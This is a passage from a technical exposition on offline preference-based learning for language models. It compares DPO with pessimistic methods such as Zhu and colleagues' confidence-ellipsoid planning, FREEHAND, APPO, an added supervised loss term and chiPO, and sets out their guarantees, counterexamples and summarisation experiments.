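A simulation with 100 responses and 16 features gave the same pattern. The 10,000 comparisons involved only 50 of the responses, and the best response was not among them. Both DPO and the two-stage method raised the best response's probability, while the probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. A second simulation used no features. Each of its 500 responses had its own parameter, and only half of them appeared in the data. DPO again shifted probability to unseen responses, but the data now contained no information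 about which of them were good.

Researchers have often observed that DPO lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. This happens in the linear example, where DPO extrapolates correctly, and in the four-response example of Huang and colleagues, where it extrapolates harmfully. In the four-response example, at $\beta = 0.05$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the safe response's probability falls from 50% to 4% because DPO moves it to a response with reward 0. A developer who sees both probabilities fall during training cannot tell from this alone whether the policy is improving.

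## Pessimistic planning with a linear reward

The greedy policy fails on the four-response counterexample because it maximizes a fitted reward that depends on a single label. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by scoring each policy at the lowest value that is plausible given the comparisons. A policy that relies on poorly measured responses then scores low even when its fitted reward is high.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

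The algorithm starts with the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\omega$. By the regression theorem, the true parameter lies with probability at least $1-\delta$ in the ellipsoid

$$\Theta = \big\{\omega : \|\omega-\hat\omega\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le f\big\},\qquad f = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda F^2}.$$

This ellipsoid is narrow in directions in which the compared responses often differ and wide in the others. (Zhu and colleagues also exclude parameters longer than $F$. Leaving this out makes the method slightly more cautious and does not affect the proof.)

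The next step scores every policy by the least favourable parameter in $\Theta$. With $u_\pi$ again denoting the policy's average features less a baseline vector $v$, the score is

$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\omega\in\Theta}\omega^\top u_\pi = \hat\omega^\top u_\pi - f\,\|u_\pi\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

The penalty is the radius of the ellipsoid times the policy's feature coverage. The algorithm returns the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest score.

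The norm applies to average features, so this policy may mix responses where a greedy policy would pick one. Suppose two responses differ from the baseline by $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the data contain little information about the second feature. Each response alone gets a large penalty. An even mixture differs from the baseline by $(1,0)$, so the uncertain feature cancels and the penalty is small.

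To derive the guarantee, let $A(\pi)=\omega^{*\top}u_\pi$ be the true advantage over the baseline, and suppose that $\omega^*$ lies in $\Theta$. For any comparison policy $\pi^\dagger$, with all norms weighted by $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$,

$$\begin{aligned}
V(\pi^\dagger)-V(\hat\pi) &= A(\pi^\dagger)-A(\hat\pi)\\
&\le A(\pi^\dagger)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\\
&\le A(\pi^\dagger)-\hat J(\pi^\dagger)\\
&= (\omega^*-\hat\omega)^\top u_{\pi^\dagger}+f\,\|u_{\pi^\dagger}\|\\
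&\le 2f\,\|u_{\pi^\dagger}\|.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the baseline cancels. The first inequality uses pessimism, because $\hat J$ is a minimum over a set that contains $\omega^*$ and so never exceeds the true advantage. The next inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score, and it removes the learned policy from the bound. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds the remaining error, which is on $\pi^\dagger$, by $f\|u_{\pi^\dagger}\|$.

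All comparison policies share the same event, so the bound holds for all of them at once:

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\max_\pi\big\{V(\pi)-2f\,\|u_\pi\|\big\}.$$

If the data cover a good policy well but the best policy badly, the algorithm still does nearly as well as the good policy. If some available policy has average feature vector $v$, then $u_\pi=0$ for that policy, and $\hat\pi$ is at least as good. If the optimiser falls short of the maximum of $\hat J$, the bound grows by the shortfall.

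### How the baseline decides the counterexample

In the counterexample, annotators compare responses 1 and 2 a total of $n-1$ times and responses 2 and 3 once. The feature coverage of each response depends on the baseline (values for large $n$, without a ridge term):

| Response | True reward | Coverage, response 3 as baseline | Coverage, response 2 as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | $\sqrt n$ | 1 |
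| 2 | −1 | $\sqrt n$ | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | $\sqrt n$ |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | $\sqrt n$ |

The radius $f$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so as $n$ grows, the penalty vanishes if the coverage is 1 and stays fixed if the coverage is $\sqrt n$. At 95% confidence, with $C=1$ and the third feature dropped, the fixed penalty is about 127. No fitted reward exceeds 2, so this penalty rules out a response.

With response 3 as the baseline, only responses 3 and 4 remain. The algorithm picks response 4 once its fitted advantage of about 0.1 exceeds its penalty, which takes about 1.6 million comparisons. Until then it picks response 3, which loses only 0.1 in reward. Most of the delay comes from the factor $1/\gamma$ in the radius. The large-sample standard error of the relevant weight is $2/\sqrt n$, so a penalty of two standard errors would fall below 0.1 after about 1,600 comparisons.

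Zhu and colleagues' rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline, which here is that of response 2. The penalties then rule out responses 3 and 4, so the algorithm always picks response 1 or 2 and loses at least one unit of reward, while the greedy policy loses 0.27 on average. Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting a constant vector does not change the policy, which is true of a greedy policy but not of a pessimistic one.

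Neither outcome contradicts the theorem. The comparisons give a precise estimate of the reward difference between responses 1 and 2, and by linearity of the equal difference between 4 and 3. Only one label links the two pairs, so the data provide little evidence about which pair is better, and the algorithm stays in the pair that contains the baseline. Response 3 works as a baseline because its pair contains the best response. If the true weight on the first feature were 1 instead of −1, the same baseline would lose a full unit of reward. A developer should therefore choose a baseline policy that would be acceptable as the final result, because the algorithm falls back on it when the data are weak.

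### A matching lower bound

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve much on this guarantee in the worst case. Their class of problems includes every prompt distribution, list of compared pairs and true parameter for which the best policy's feature coverage is at most $\Lambda$, measured with a baseline of zero. For $d>6$, $\Lambda\ge2$ and enough comparisons, they construct features for which every algorithm has a gap of at least

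$$c\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

on some problem in the class, where $c$ is a universal constant.

The construction has $d/3$ equally likely prompts with three responses each. Response 3 has reward 0 and response 2 has reward $1/d+\Delta$. Response 1 is better or worse than response 2 by $\Delta$, with the sign set separately for each prompt. Only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons involve response 1, so its reward on each prompt is estimated from $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ comparisons, with a standard error of about $0.8\,\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. If $\Delta$ is of this size, any algorithm picks the wrong response on a constant fraction of the prompts and loses $\Delta$ on each.

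The pessimistic guarantee depends on $\Lambda$, $d$ and $n$ in the same way as the lower bound, so Zhu and colleagues call the algorithm minimax optimal, meaning that no other algorithm has a smaller worst-case gap over the class, up to a constant factor. The two bounds do not match in the curvature factor $1/\gamma$.

Minimax optimality also does not mean that pessimism is better on a typical problem. In the hard construction, the data cover every response about as well as the best one, so a greedy policy achieves the same rate. Pessimism does better on other problems in the class, such as the counterexample, where the best response is well covered and an inferior one is not.

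The lower bound is stated for $n$ of order $d\Lambda^2$, but its proof needs more data. The proof assumes $\Delta<1/(6d)$ to limit the parameter's length. With the proof's choice of $\Delta$, this requires $n>12d^3\Lambda^2$, or more than 48 million comparisons for $d=100$ and $\Lambda=2$. Calculating the length directly relaxes the condition to order $d^2\Lambda^2$, about 84,000 comparisons in the same case. The proof does not rule out a better algorithm for smaller data sets.

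### Confidence sets for general rewards

The ellipsoid depends on the reward being linear in its parameters. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues obtain an error bound with an extra term that grows with the curvature of the reward in its parameters. They leave open how to remove this term, which does not shrink with more data.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids the problem by working with reward functions instead of parameters. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function in a class $\mathcal R$ that explains the labels almost as well as the best fit $\hat r$:

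$$\mathcal R_n = \big\{r\in\mathcal R:\ \log L_n(r)\ge \log L_n(\hat r)-\zeta\big\}.$$

Here $L_n$ is the likelihood of the $n$ labels. The slack $\zeta$ is of order $\log(N/\delta)$, where $N$ is a bracketing number, roughly the number of distinguishable preference models in the class. For linear rewards, $\log N$ is $d$ up to a logarithmic factor. FREEHAND then returns the policy that maximises

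$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R_n}\big\{V_r(\pi)-V_r(\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})\big\},$$

where $V_r$ is the value under reward $r$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a baseline policy, which replaces the baseline vector.

The coverage coefficient for this method compares errors in reward differences. With $e_r=r^*-r$, it is

$$C_r(\pi^\dagger)=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^\dagger,\,y'\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e_r(x,y)-e_r(x,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\mathrm{data}}\big[(e_r(x,y)-e_r(x,y'))^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

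The numerator is the amount by which $r$ undervalues the comparison policy relative to the baseline, and the denominator is the typical error of $r$ on the compared pairs. The numerator is signed, rather than an absolute value, because a reward that overvalues the comparison policy cannot cause the algorithm to reject it. If the baseline is the policy that generated one of the two responses in each pair, the coefficient is at most the square root of the largest density ratio between the comparison policy and the policy that generated the other response. The coefficient reaches this bound when $\mathcal R$ contains all functions and can be far smaller for a restricted class.

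If the true reward lies in $\mathcal R$ and all rewards in $\mathcal R$ lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{C_r(\pi^\dagger)}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\gamma$ is now the smallest slope of the preference function over reward differences up to $r_{\max}$. The argument has the same structure as in the linear case. With high probability, $\mathcal R_n$ contains the true reward, so the score never exceeds the true advantage. Every other reward in the set fits the labels nearly as well and therefore has a small error on the compared pairs. The coefficient converts this error into an error on the comparison policy.

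For linear rewards, one can replace the average over the data distribution in the denominator with the average over the observed pairs. The coefficient is then at most the feature coverage, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, so the result recovers the bound of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. It also has a better constant when the rewards vary less than the norm caps allow, because the number of comparisons contains a factor of $e^{2r_{\max}}$ instead of $e^{4F}$. With $r_{\max}=2$ and $F=3$, these factors are about 55 and 163,000.

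*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves a lower bound as well. Over all problems in which the best policy's density ratio is at most $C_\infty$, every algorithm has an expected gap of at least order

$$\min\left\{C_\infty-1,\ \sqrt{\frac{C_\infty-1}{n}}\right\}$$

on some problem, even if the learner knows the distribution of one of the two responses. The dependence on coverage and sample size nearly matches the upper bound when $n$ is large. The hard problems can use any reward function, so this does not rule out the smaller coefficients that linear rewards allow.

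The same paper has a version without pessimism, for annotators who compare two actions by the outcome each would lead to if the best policy took over afterwards. This version picks the action with the highest fitted value at each step. Its coverage coefficient involves an action drawn uniformly from all available actions, so one of the two compared actions must range over all of them. This is feasible for a robot with a few possible moves, but not when each action is a whole response.

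### Two ways to combine pessimism with a KL penalty

All the guarantees so far are for true reward alone. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* adds pessimism to the KL-regularised objective for linear rewards, in two versions. One penalises the policy's average features:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-f\,\|u_\pi\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

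The other lowers the reward of each response separately,

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-f\,\|\phi(x,y)-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

and then applies the usual closed form to $\tilde r$, so that $\hat\pi\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\tilde r/\beta}$. For any comparison policy $\pi$, the guarantees on the difference in regularised value are

$$2f\,\|u_\pi\|\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2f\,\mathbb E_\pi\|\phi(x,y)-v\|-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

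respectively, again with weighted norms and the KL divergence averaged over prompts.

The proof for average features repeats the derivation above with the KL terms included in the score. For the separate penalties, the closed form further tightens the bound because, under $\tilde r$, any policy $\pi$ falls short of the optimum $\hat\pi$ by exactly $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\hat\pi)$, which is the subtracted term. Pessimism removes the error on $\hat\pi$ as before, since $\tilde r$ understates every response's advantage over the baseline.

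The guarantee without pessimism contains the factor $e^{R/(2\beta)}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. In both bounds, the coverage of the comparison policy replaces this factor. When the data come from the reference policy, the feature coverage of $\pi^*_\beta$ relative to the data average can itself be of order $e^{R/(2\beta)}$, but it is often much smaller.

By Jensen's inequality, the penalty on average features is never larger than the average of the separate penalties, and it can be much smaller. In the earlier example with accuracy and politeness as features and the data average as the baseline, the policy that matches the data has a feature coverage of 0, while the average of its separate penalties is 0.86 times the radius. In general, for a single prompt, the squared norms $\|\phi-v\|^2$ average $d/2$ under the data policy. The separate penalties can therefore introduce a factor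 of order $\sqrt d$ on top of the $\sqrt d$ in the radius.

Penalising average features also guarantees improvement over a chosen policy. If $v$ is the average feature vector of the reference policy, the learned policy's true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them, however poor the coverage. Penalising responses separately does not guarantee this, because the penalties are positive even for typical responses of the reference policy.

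A fixed baseline $v$ causes a further problem for separate penalties when some features depend only on the prompt. Comparisons provide no information about such a feature, so an unusual value at a prompt inflates the penalty of every response to it. The bound can then become vacuous even though the feature does not affect which response is best. Replacing $v$ with the reference policy's average features at each prompt solves this, and the proof still holds.

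Separate penalties have the practical advantage of changing only the reward. A developer can use $\tilde r$ with an existing PPO implementation, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* also derives a DPO-style loss from $\tilde r$.

### Avoiding the search over a confidence set

With fixed features, the pessimism penalty takes little computation. For 4,096 features, the inverse of $\Sigma+\lambda I$ has about 17 million entries, and computing the penalty for a response takes about as many multiplications, far fewer than generating the response with a large language model. Penalising average features is somewhat harder, because the penalty couples all the prompts. The objective is still concave in the policy's probabilities, but not in the parameters of a softmax policy.

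Pessimism is harder to compute when the reward model is a neural network with all its weights trained. The set $\mathcal R_n$ then contains every network that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one, and the minimum over it has no closed form. To score a policy, one would have to search these networks for the one that gives it the lowest value, and repeat the search whenever the policy changes. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that this step is computationally hard in general and suggests turning the constraint into a penalty term. Zhu and colleagues point to heuristic methods from offline reinforcement learning and regard InstructGPT's regularisation towards its starting model as a form of pessimism. However, the earlier examples with rare responses show that this KL penalty is a weak substitute.

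*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* replaces the set with a game between a policy and a reward model. For each policy $\pi$, the reward model solves

$$\min_r\ V_r(\pi)-V_r(\mu)+\lambda_g\,\mathcal E(r,\hat r),\qquad \mathcal E(r,\hat r)=\mathbb E_{\tau,\tau'\sim\mu}\big|\{r(\tau)-r(\tau')\}-\{\hat r(\tau)-\hat r(\tau')\}\big|,$$

and the policy maximises the resulting value. Here $\mu$ is the policy that generated the data, $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are whole sequences of states and actions, and $\lambda_g$ is a fixed weight. The reward model tries to make the policy look bad compared with the data, but pays for every departure from the fitted reward on sequences like those in the data.

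Because $\mathcal E$ uses an absolute value, if a policy's density ratio to the data is at most $C_\infty$, changing the reward from $\hat r$ to $r$ can lower the policy's relative value by at most $C_\infty\,\mathcal E(r,\hat r)$. When $\lambda_g\ge C_\infty$, moving the reward model away from $\hat r$ therefore doesn't improve its objective, and the policy keeps its fitted value. Only policies whose density ratio exceeds $\lambda_g$ can lose value, so $\lambda_g$ acts as a threshold for acceptable coverage.

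The more obvious penalty, the loss in likelihood relative to $\hat r$, does not have this property. This penalty is roughly quadratic near $\hat r$, whereas the gain from moving away is linear, so a small move always produces a net gain. With a fixed penalty weight, the game would then lower the estimated value of even well-covered policies by an amount that does not shrink as the data grow.

For an exact solution of the game, a guarantee follows in a few lines. The score of the learned policy is at most its true advantage over $\mu$ plus $\lambda_g\mathcal E(r^*,\hat r)$, because the reward model could have chosen $r^*$. A comparison policy with density ratio $C_\infty\le\lambda_g$ keeps its fitted value, which is at least its true advantage minus $C_\infty\mathcal E(r^*,\hat r)$. The learned policy has the higher score, so its gap is at most

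$$(\lambda_g+C_\infty)\,\mathcal E(r^*,\hat r).$$

The last factor is the fitted reward's error on the data, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. This bound uses density ratios, so it loses the advantage of feature coverage.

The practical algorithm, APPO, approximately solves the game by alternating updates. It starts with a uniformly random policy, and in each round it raises the probability of actions with high estimated values and lowers the probability of the others. The final policy is the average over all rounds. One version runs the current policy to collect new sequences. The main version uses only recorded sequences. It learns a model of the environment and lets the adversary choose the action values directly instead of choosing the reward. Unlabelled sequences are enough to estimate $\mathcal E$, so only the initial reward fit needs annotators.

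*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* proves a sample complexity bound for APPO under standard assumptions on the function classes and a bounded density ratio for whole sequences. In experiments on continuous control tasks with neural networks, APPO performed about as well as the best existing methods. These results show that the game is practical to train, but not that its pessimism improves on methods without a guarantee.

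## Pessimism built into the training loss

DPO has no explicit reward model, so it can't be made pessimistic by searching over plausible rewards. Making it pessimistic requires changing its loss or how the trained policy generates responses. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) adds a supervised term to the loss, and *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen et al., 2024) proposes a similar one.

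### A supervised term from an adversarial reward

The derivation starts from a game between a policy and a reward:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\alpha\big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_b}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)+L(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $L(r)$ is the average logistic loss of the reward on the comparisons, $\pi_b$ is a baseline policy, and $\alpha>0$ sets the degree of pessimism. The minimizing reward fits the labels well but is low for the policy relative to the baseline.

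If one can exchange the maximum and the minimum, the game turns into a single loss. For a fixed reward $r$, the best policy is the closed form $\pi_r\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and its regularised value is the average of $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. The baseline's expected reward is the average of $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$ over its responses. The terms in $Z_r$ cancel, and $L(r)$ equals the DPO loss of $\pi_r$. Up to a constant, what remains is

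$$\min_\pi\; L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_b}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big].$$

The added term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on responses from $\pi_b$. Liu and colleagues suggest using the preferred responses in the data or responses from the initial model.

They illustrate the effect with three responses, a, b and c, whose rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the data contain only one comparison, in which a beats b. Any policy that never gives b minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives c half the time. With a supervised term on the preferred response, the minimiser always gives a. If the supervised term instead uses the reference policy, c keeps its original 10%, because the DPO loss does not constrain the combined probability of a and b.

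Changing $\beta$ in DPO does not have this effect because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it only scales the gradient from each comparison, whereas the supervised term also changes the gradient's direction. For a linear reward, the gradient of the added term with respect to $\omega$ is $\alpha u_\pi$, where $u_\pi$ is the learned policy's average features minus the baseline's. Training therefore lowers the weights of features that are more common in the policy's responses than in the baseline's.

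### Linear rewards and the convexity condition

The exchange requires a convex reward class, meaning the average of any two candidate rewards is also a candidate. Linear rewards with $\|\omega\|\le F$ satisfy this because averaging two of them averages their parameters. The objective is also convex in $\omega$ and concave in the policy's probabilities, as the minimax theorem requires. For $\beta>0$, each reward has a unique best policy, so the exchange preserves the solution as well as its value.

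The argument does not need the induced linear softmax policies to form a convex set of probability distributions. An equal mixture of two of these policies is usually not a linear softmax policy, but the argument never uses such mixtures as candidates for the loss.

A guarantee for the linear case follows from the regression proof. Write $g$ for the gradient noise $\|\nabla L(\omega^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, which is of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$, and assume that $\Sigma$ is invertible. Apart from the KL term, one can score a policy by

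$$S(\pi)=\min_\omega\Big\{\omega^\top u_\pi+\tfrac1\alpha\big(L(\omega)-L(\omega^*)\big)\Big\}.$$

Putting $\omega=\omega^*$ shows that $S(\pi)$ never exceeds the true advantage over the baseline. For any other parameter, let $t=\|\omega-\omega^*\|_\Sigma$. The advantage can fall by at most $t\,\|u_\pi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, while the loss rises by at least $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2-gt$. Minimising over $t$ bounds the total underestimate, and the usual pessimism argument gives

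$$V(\pi^\dagger)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\big(g+\alpha\|u_{\pi^\dagger}\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\big)^2}{2\alpha\gamma}+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\dagger\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

With $\alpha=g/\|u_{\pi^\dagger}\|$, the first term is $2g\|u_{\pi^\dagger}\|/\gamma$, the same order as the bound for planning with an ellipsoid. This choice depends on the coverage of a good policy, which is unknown in practice. Setting $\alpha=g$ avoids this dependence, but the bound then grows with the square of the coverage. The general theorem of Liu and colleagues has the same form, a gap of order $C^2\sqrt{N_{\mathcal R}/n}$, where $C$ measures how well the comparisons cover $\pi^\dagger$ and $N_{\mathcal R}$ measures the complexity of the reward class. For the KL term to vanish as well, $\beta$ must shrink as the amount of data grows.

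As with pessimistic planning, the result depends on the baseline. In Zhu and colleagues' counterexample, almost every preferred response is response 1 or 2, both of which are bad. A supervised term on the preferred responses keeps nearly all the probability on these two, and the policy loses about one unit of reward.

Huang and colleagues show how the method can fail without convexity. They add a second prompt, which penalises a large $\beta$, to their example with a safe response and two rare ones. When neither rare response appears in the data, the two candidate reward functions have the same DPO loss. Their supervised losses are also equal, because the rare responses have equal reference probability and swapping them changes nothing, so the supervised term cannot break the tie for any $\alpha$. Choosing the wrong function reduces the reward by at least 1/16 when $\beta\le 1/(2\ln n)$ and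 by at least $\ln 2/(16\ln n)$ when $\beta$ is larger. The original game avoids this failure because it evaluates each policy against both functions, which favours the safe response.

Adding the averages of the two functions to the class fixes the failure in this example. The midpoint gives both rare responses a reward of 1/2. It fits the data as well as either original function and has a strictly lower supervised loss. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$, the resulting policy gives the safe response with probability 99.8%, and its gap on that prompt is about 0.00002, compared with 0.48 for DPO after an unlucky tie-break.

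Liu and colleagues describe their regularity conditions as mild, but Huang and colleagues consider convexity unrealistic for neural networks, because the average of two networks' outputs need not be the output of any network of the same size. Huang and colleagues' counterexample rules out a guarantee for arbitrary reward classes. It is weaker evidence about large networks, which can often approximate such averages, and it relies on an exact tie between two functions.

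Researchers also disagree about Cen and colleagues' guarantee for linear models. Huang and colleagues describe it as a single-policy result, but Barla and colleagues say it still contains an all-policy coverage term. The bound derived above has no such term, so the loss itself does not require one when rewards are linear.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues followed the training recipes of two series of chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma. With DPO, the probability of the preferred responses fell substantially during training, and adding the supervised term greatly reduced this fall. The resulting models also scored higher than the DPO models on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. These benchmark results are better evidence of improved quality than the smaller fall in probability, which is unsurprising because the supervised term directly rewards a high probability for the preferred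 responses.

### Changing the link function

Huang and colleagues leave out the supervised term and change the function that turns density ratios into rewards. DPO uses $\beta\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Their method, $\chi^2$-preference optimisation ($\chi$PO), uses $\beta h(z)$ with

$$h(z)=z+\log z.$$

The method clips each difference in implicit reward to $[-2R_{\max}, 2R_{\max}]$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the true reward. The loss is otherwise the logistic loss of DPO.

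The new link comes from a stronger penalty. Instead of the KL divergence alone, consider the objective

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\Big(\tfrac12\big(C_1(\pi)-1\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big),$$

where $C_1$ is the average density ratio relative to the reference policy. At the optimum, $r(x,y)-\beta h(z)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. As in DPO, this constant cancels when one compares two responses. The $C_1$ term supplies the pessimism. The KL term is needed because the $C_1$ term alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula no longer holds. Its weight can be any positive fraction of $\beta$ without affecting the guarantee.

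For linear rewards, the optimal policy is generally not a linear softmax policy, because $h$ is not a logarithm. A developer has to use the policy class in which $\beta h(z)$ is linear in the features, up to a term that depends on the prompt. If the clipping has no effect, the fit is then the same logistic regression as in DPO and returns the same $\hat\omega$, and only the conversion of fitted rewards into probabilities differs.

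This conversion limits how far a response's probability can rise. Density ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so at least one response to each prompt has a ratio of at most 1, and therefore $h(z)\le1$. If the fitted rewards have range $R$, any other response has $h(z)\le 1+R/\beta$, which implies

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\;\le\;1+\frac R\beta.$$

With a KL penalty alone, the ratio can reach $e^{R/\beta}$. For the rare response with reference probability 0.001 whose reward the fit overestimates by 1, the two penalties give:

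| $\beta$ | Probability with the KL penalty | Probability with $\chi$PO | Density ratio with $\chi$PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.9% | 8.8 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 9.6% | 96 |

The ratio grows roughly in proportion to $1/\beta$, as long as the response's total probability stays well below 1.

In the four-response example with $n=1{,}000$ and an unlucky tie-break, $\chi$PO has a gap of 0.003 at $\beta=0.05$, while DPO has a gap of about 0.03 even at its best $\beta$. But a strong penalty widens the gap for both methods. At $\beta=0.5$, it is 0.19 for $\chi$PO and 0.13 for DPO. The gap is larger for $\chi$PO because it also holds back the shift towards the safe response more strongly.

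### The guarantee and its proof

The main theorem assumes rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}\ge1$ and pairs in which both responses come from the reference policy. The policy class $\Pi$ must contain the optimal policy for the new objective under the true reward. For every policy in the class, the implicit rewards of two responses to a prompt may differ by at most $V_{\max}\ge R_{\max}$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all comparison policies at once, the gap $V(\pi^\dagger)-V(\hat\pi)$ is at most a universal constant times

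$$V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_1(\pi^\dagger)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta\,C_1(\pi^\dagger)+\frac{V_{\max}^2e^{4R_{\max}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

For linear rewards, a covering argument replaces $\log|\Pi|$ by the dimension, up to a logarithmic factor.

The proof rests on a property of the learned policy $\hat\pi$. If one treats $\hat r=\beta h(\hat\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as a reward, $\hat\pi$ maximises the penalised objective for that reward. Training thus produces a pessimistic policy without a separate optimisation step. Let $e_n$ be the root-mean-square error of the implicit reward differences on pairs from the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the reward error on any policy $\pi$, relative to the reference policy, is at most $\sqrt{C_1(\pi)}\,e_n$. On the learned policy, the penalty offsets this error:

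$$\sqrt{C_1(\hat\pi)}\,e_n-\tfrac\beta2\big(C_1(\hat\pi)-1\big)\;\le\;\frac{e_n^2}{2\beta}+\frac\beta2.$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the coverage of $\hat\pi$. A KL penalty cannot achieve this, because a policy with a moderate KL divergence can have an enormous $C_1$. The comparison policy contributes $\sqrt{C_1(\pi^\dagger)}\,e_n$ and a penalty of order $\beta C_1(\pi^\dagger)$. Since $e_n^2$ is of order $V_{\max}^2e^{4R_{\max}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, adding these terms gives the theorem. (The published proof sketch prints the bound on $e_n^2$ without squaring $V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}$, but the theorem requires the square.)

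Ignoring other factors, the gap is of order $\sqrt{C_1(\pi^\dagger)/n}$ if a developer knows $C_1(\pi^\dagger)$ and sets $\beta$ accordingly. Setting $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ without accounting for coverage gives a gap of order $C_1(\pi^\dagger)/\sqrt n$. Huang and colleagues also prove that some value of $\beta$ achieves the better rate for all comparison policies at once, but they do not know how to find it from the data.

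The constants are large even when the range of rewards is small. With $R_{\max}=1$, $V_{\max}=2$, $C_1(\pi^\dagger)=2$ and $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)=100$, the leading term, excluding the universal constant, falls to 0.1 only after about 4.4 million comparisons.

The bound on implicit rewards limits every density ratio in the class to about $V_{\max}/\beta$, but relying on this limit alone for coverage requires more comparisons than using pessimism. An all-policy analysis with this limit would give an error of order $\beta^{-1/2}n^{-1/2}$ plus a bias of order $\beta$. Balancing the two gives a rate of $n^{-1/3}$, so reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ comparisons, while the pessimistic analysis needs only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

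A slightly smoothed $C_1$ penalty can also replace the KL penalty in the two-stage method. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for this version, with $R_{\max}$ in place of $V_{\max}$ and additional terms for the number of unlabelled prompts and the error of the policy optimiser.

These guarantees depend on the Bradley-Terry model. Arbitrary preferences may contain cycles, such as a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. For this setting, Huang and colleagues aim for a policy that no other policy beats on average. They construct two problems in which the data cover such a policy with a density ratio of at most 2, yet at any sample size, every algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/8 on one of them. Without a reward to connect the comparisons, covering one good policy is not enough, because a learner must also estimate how that policy performs against its competitors.

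### Summarisation experiments with $\chi$PO

Huang and colleagues compared $\chi$PO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a fine-tuned Pythia model with one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three seeds, with standard errors:

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% (1.3) | 55.8% (2.1) |
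| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% (0.6) | 50.3% (0.8) |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% (1.6) | 38.0% (0.7) |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% (1.6) | 14.7% (3.9) |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% (2.3) | 3.4% (1.5) |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% (0.8) | 0.5% (0.2) |

With the usual setting for DPO, $\beta=0.05$ and one pass, DPO and $\chi$PO performed about equally well. With longer training or a smaller $\beta$, DPO deteriorated much more than $\chi$PO, though $\chi$PO still lost eight points between the second and fourth pass at $\beta=0.05$.

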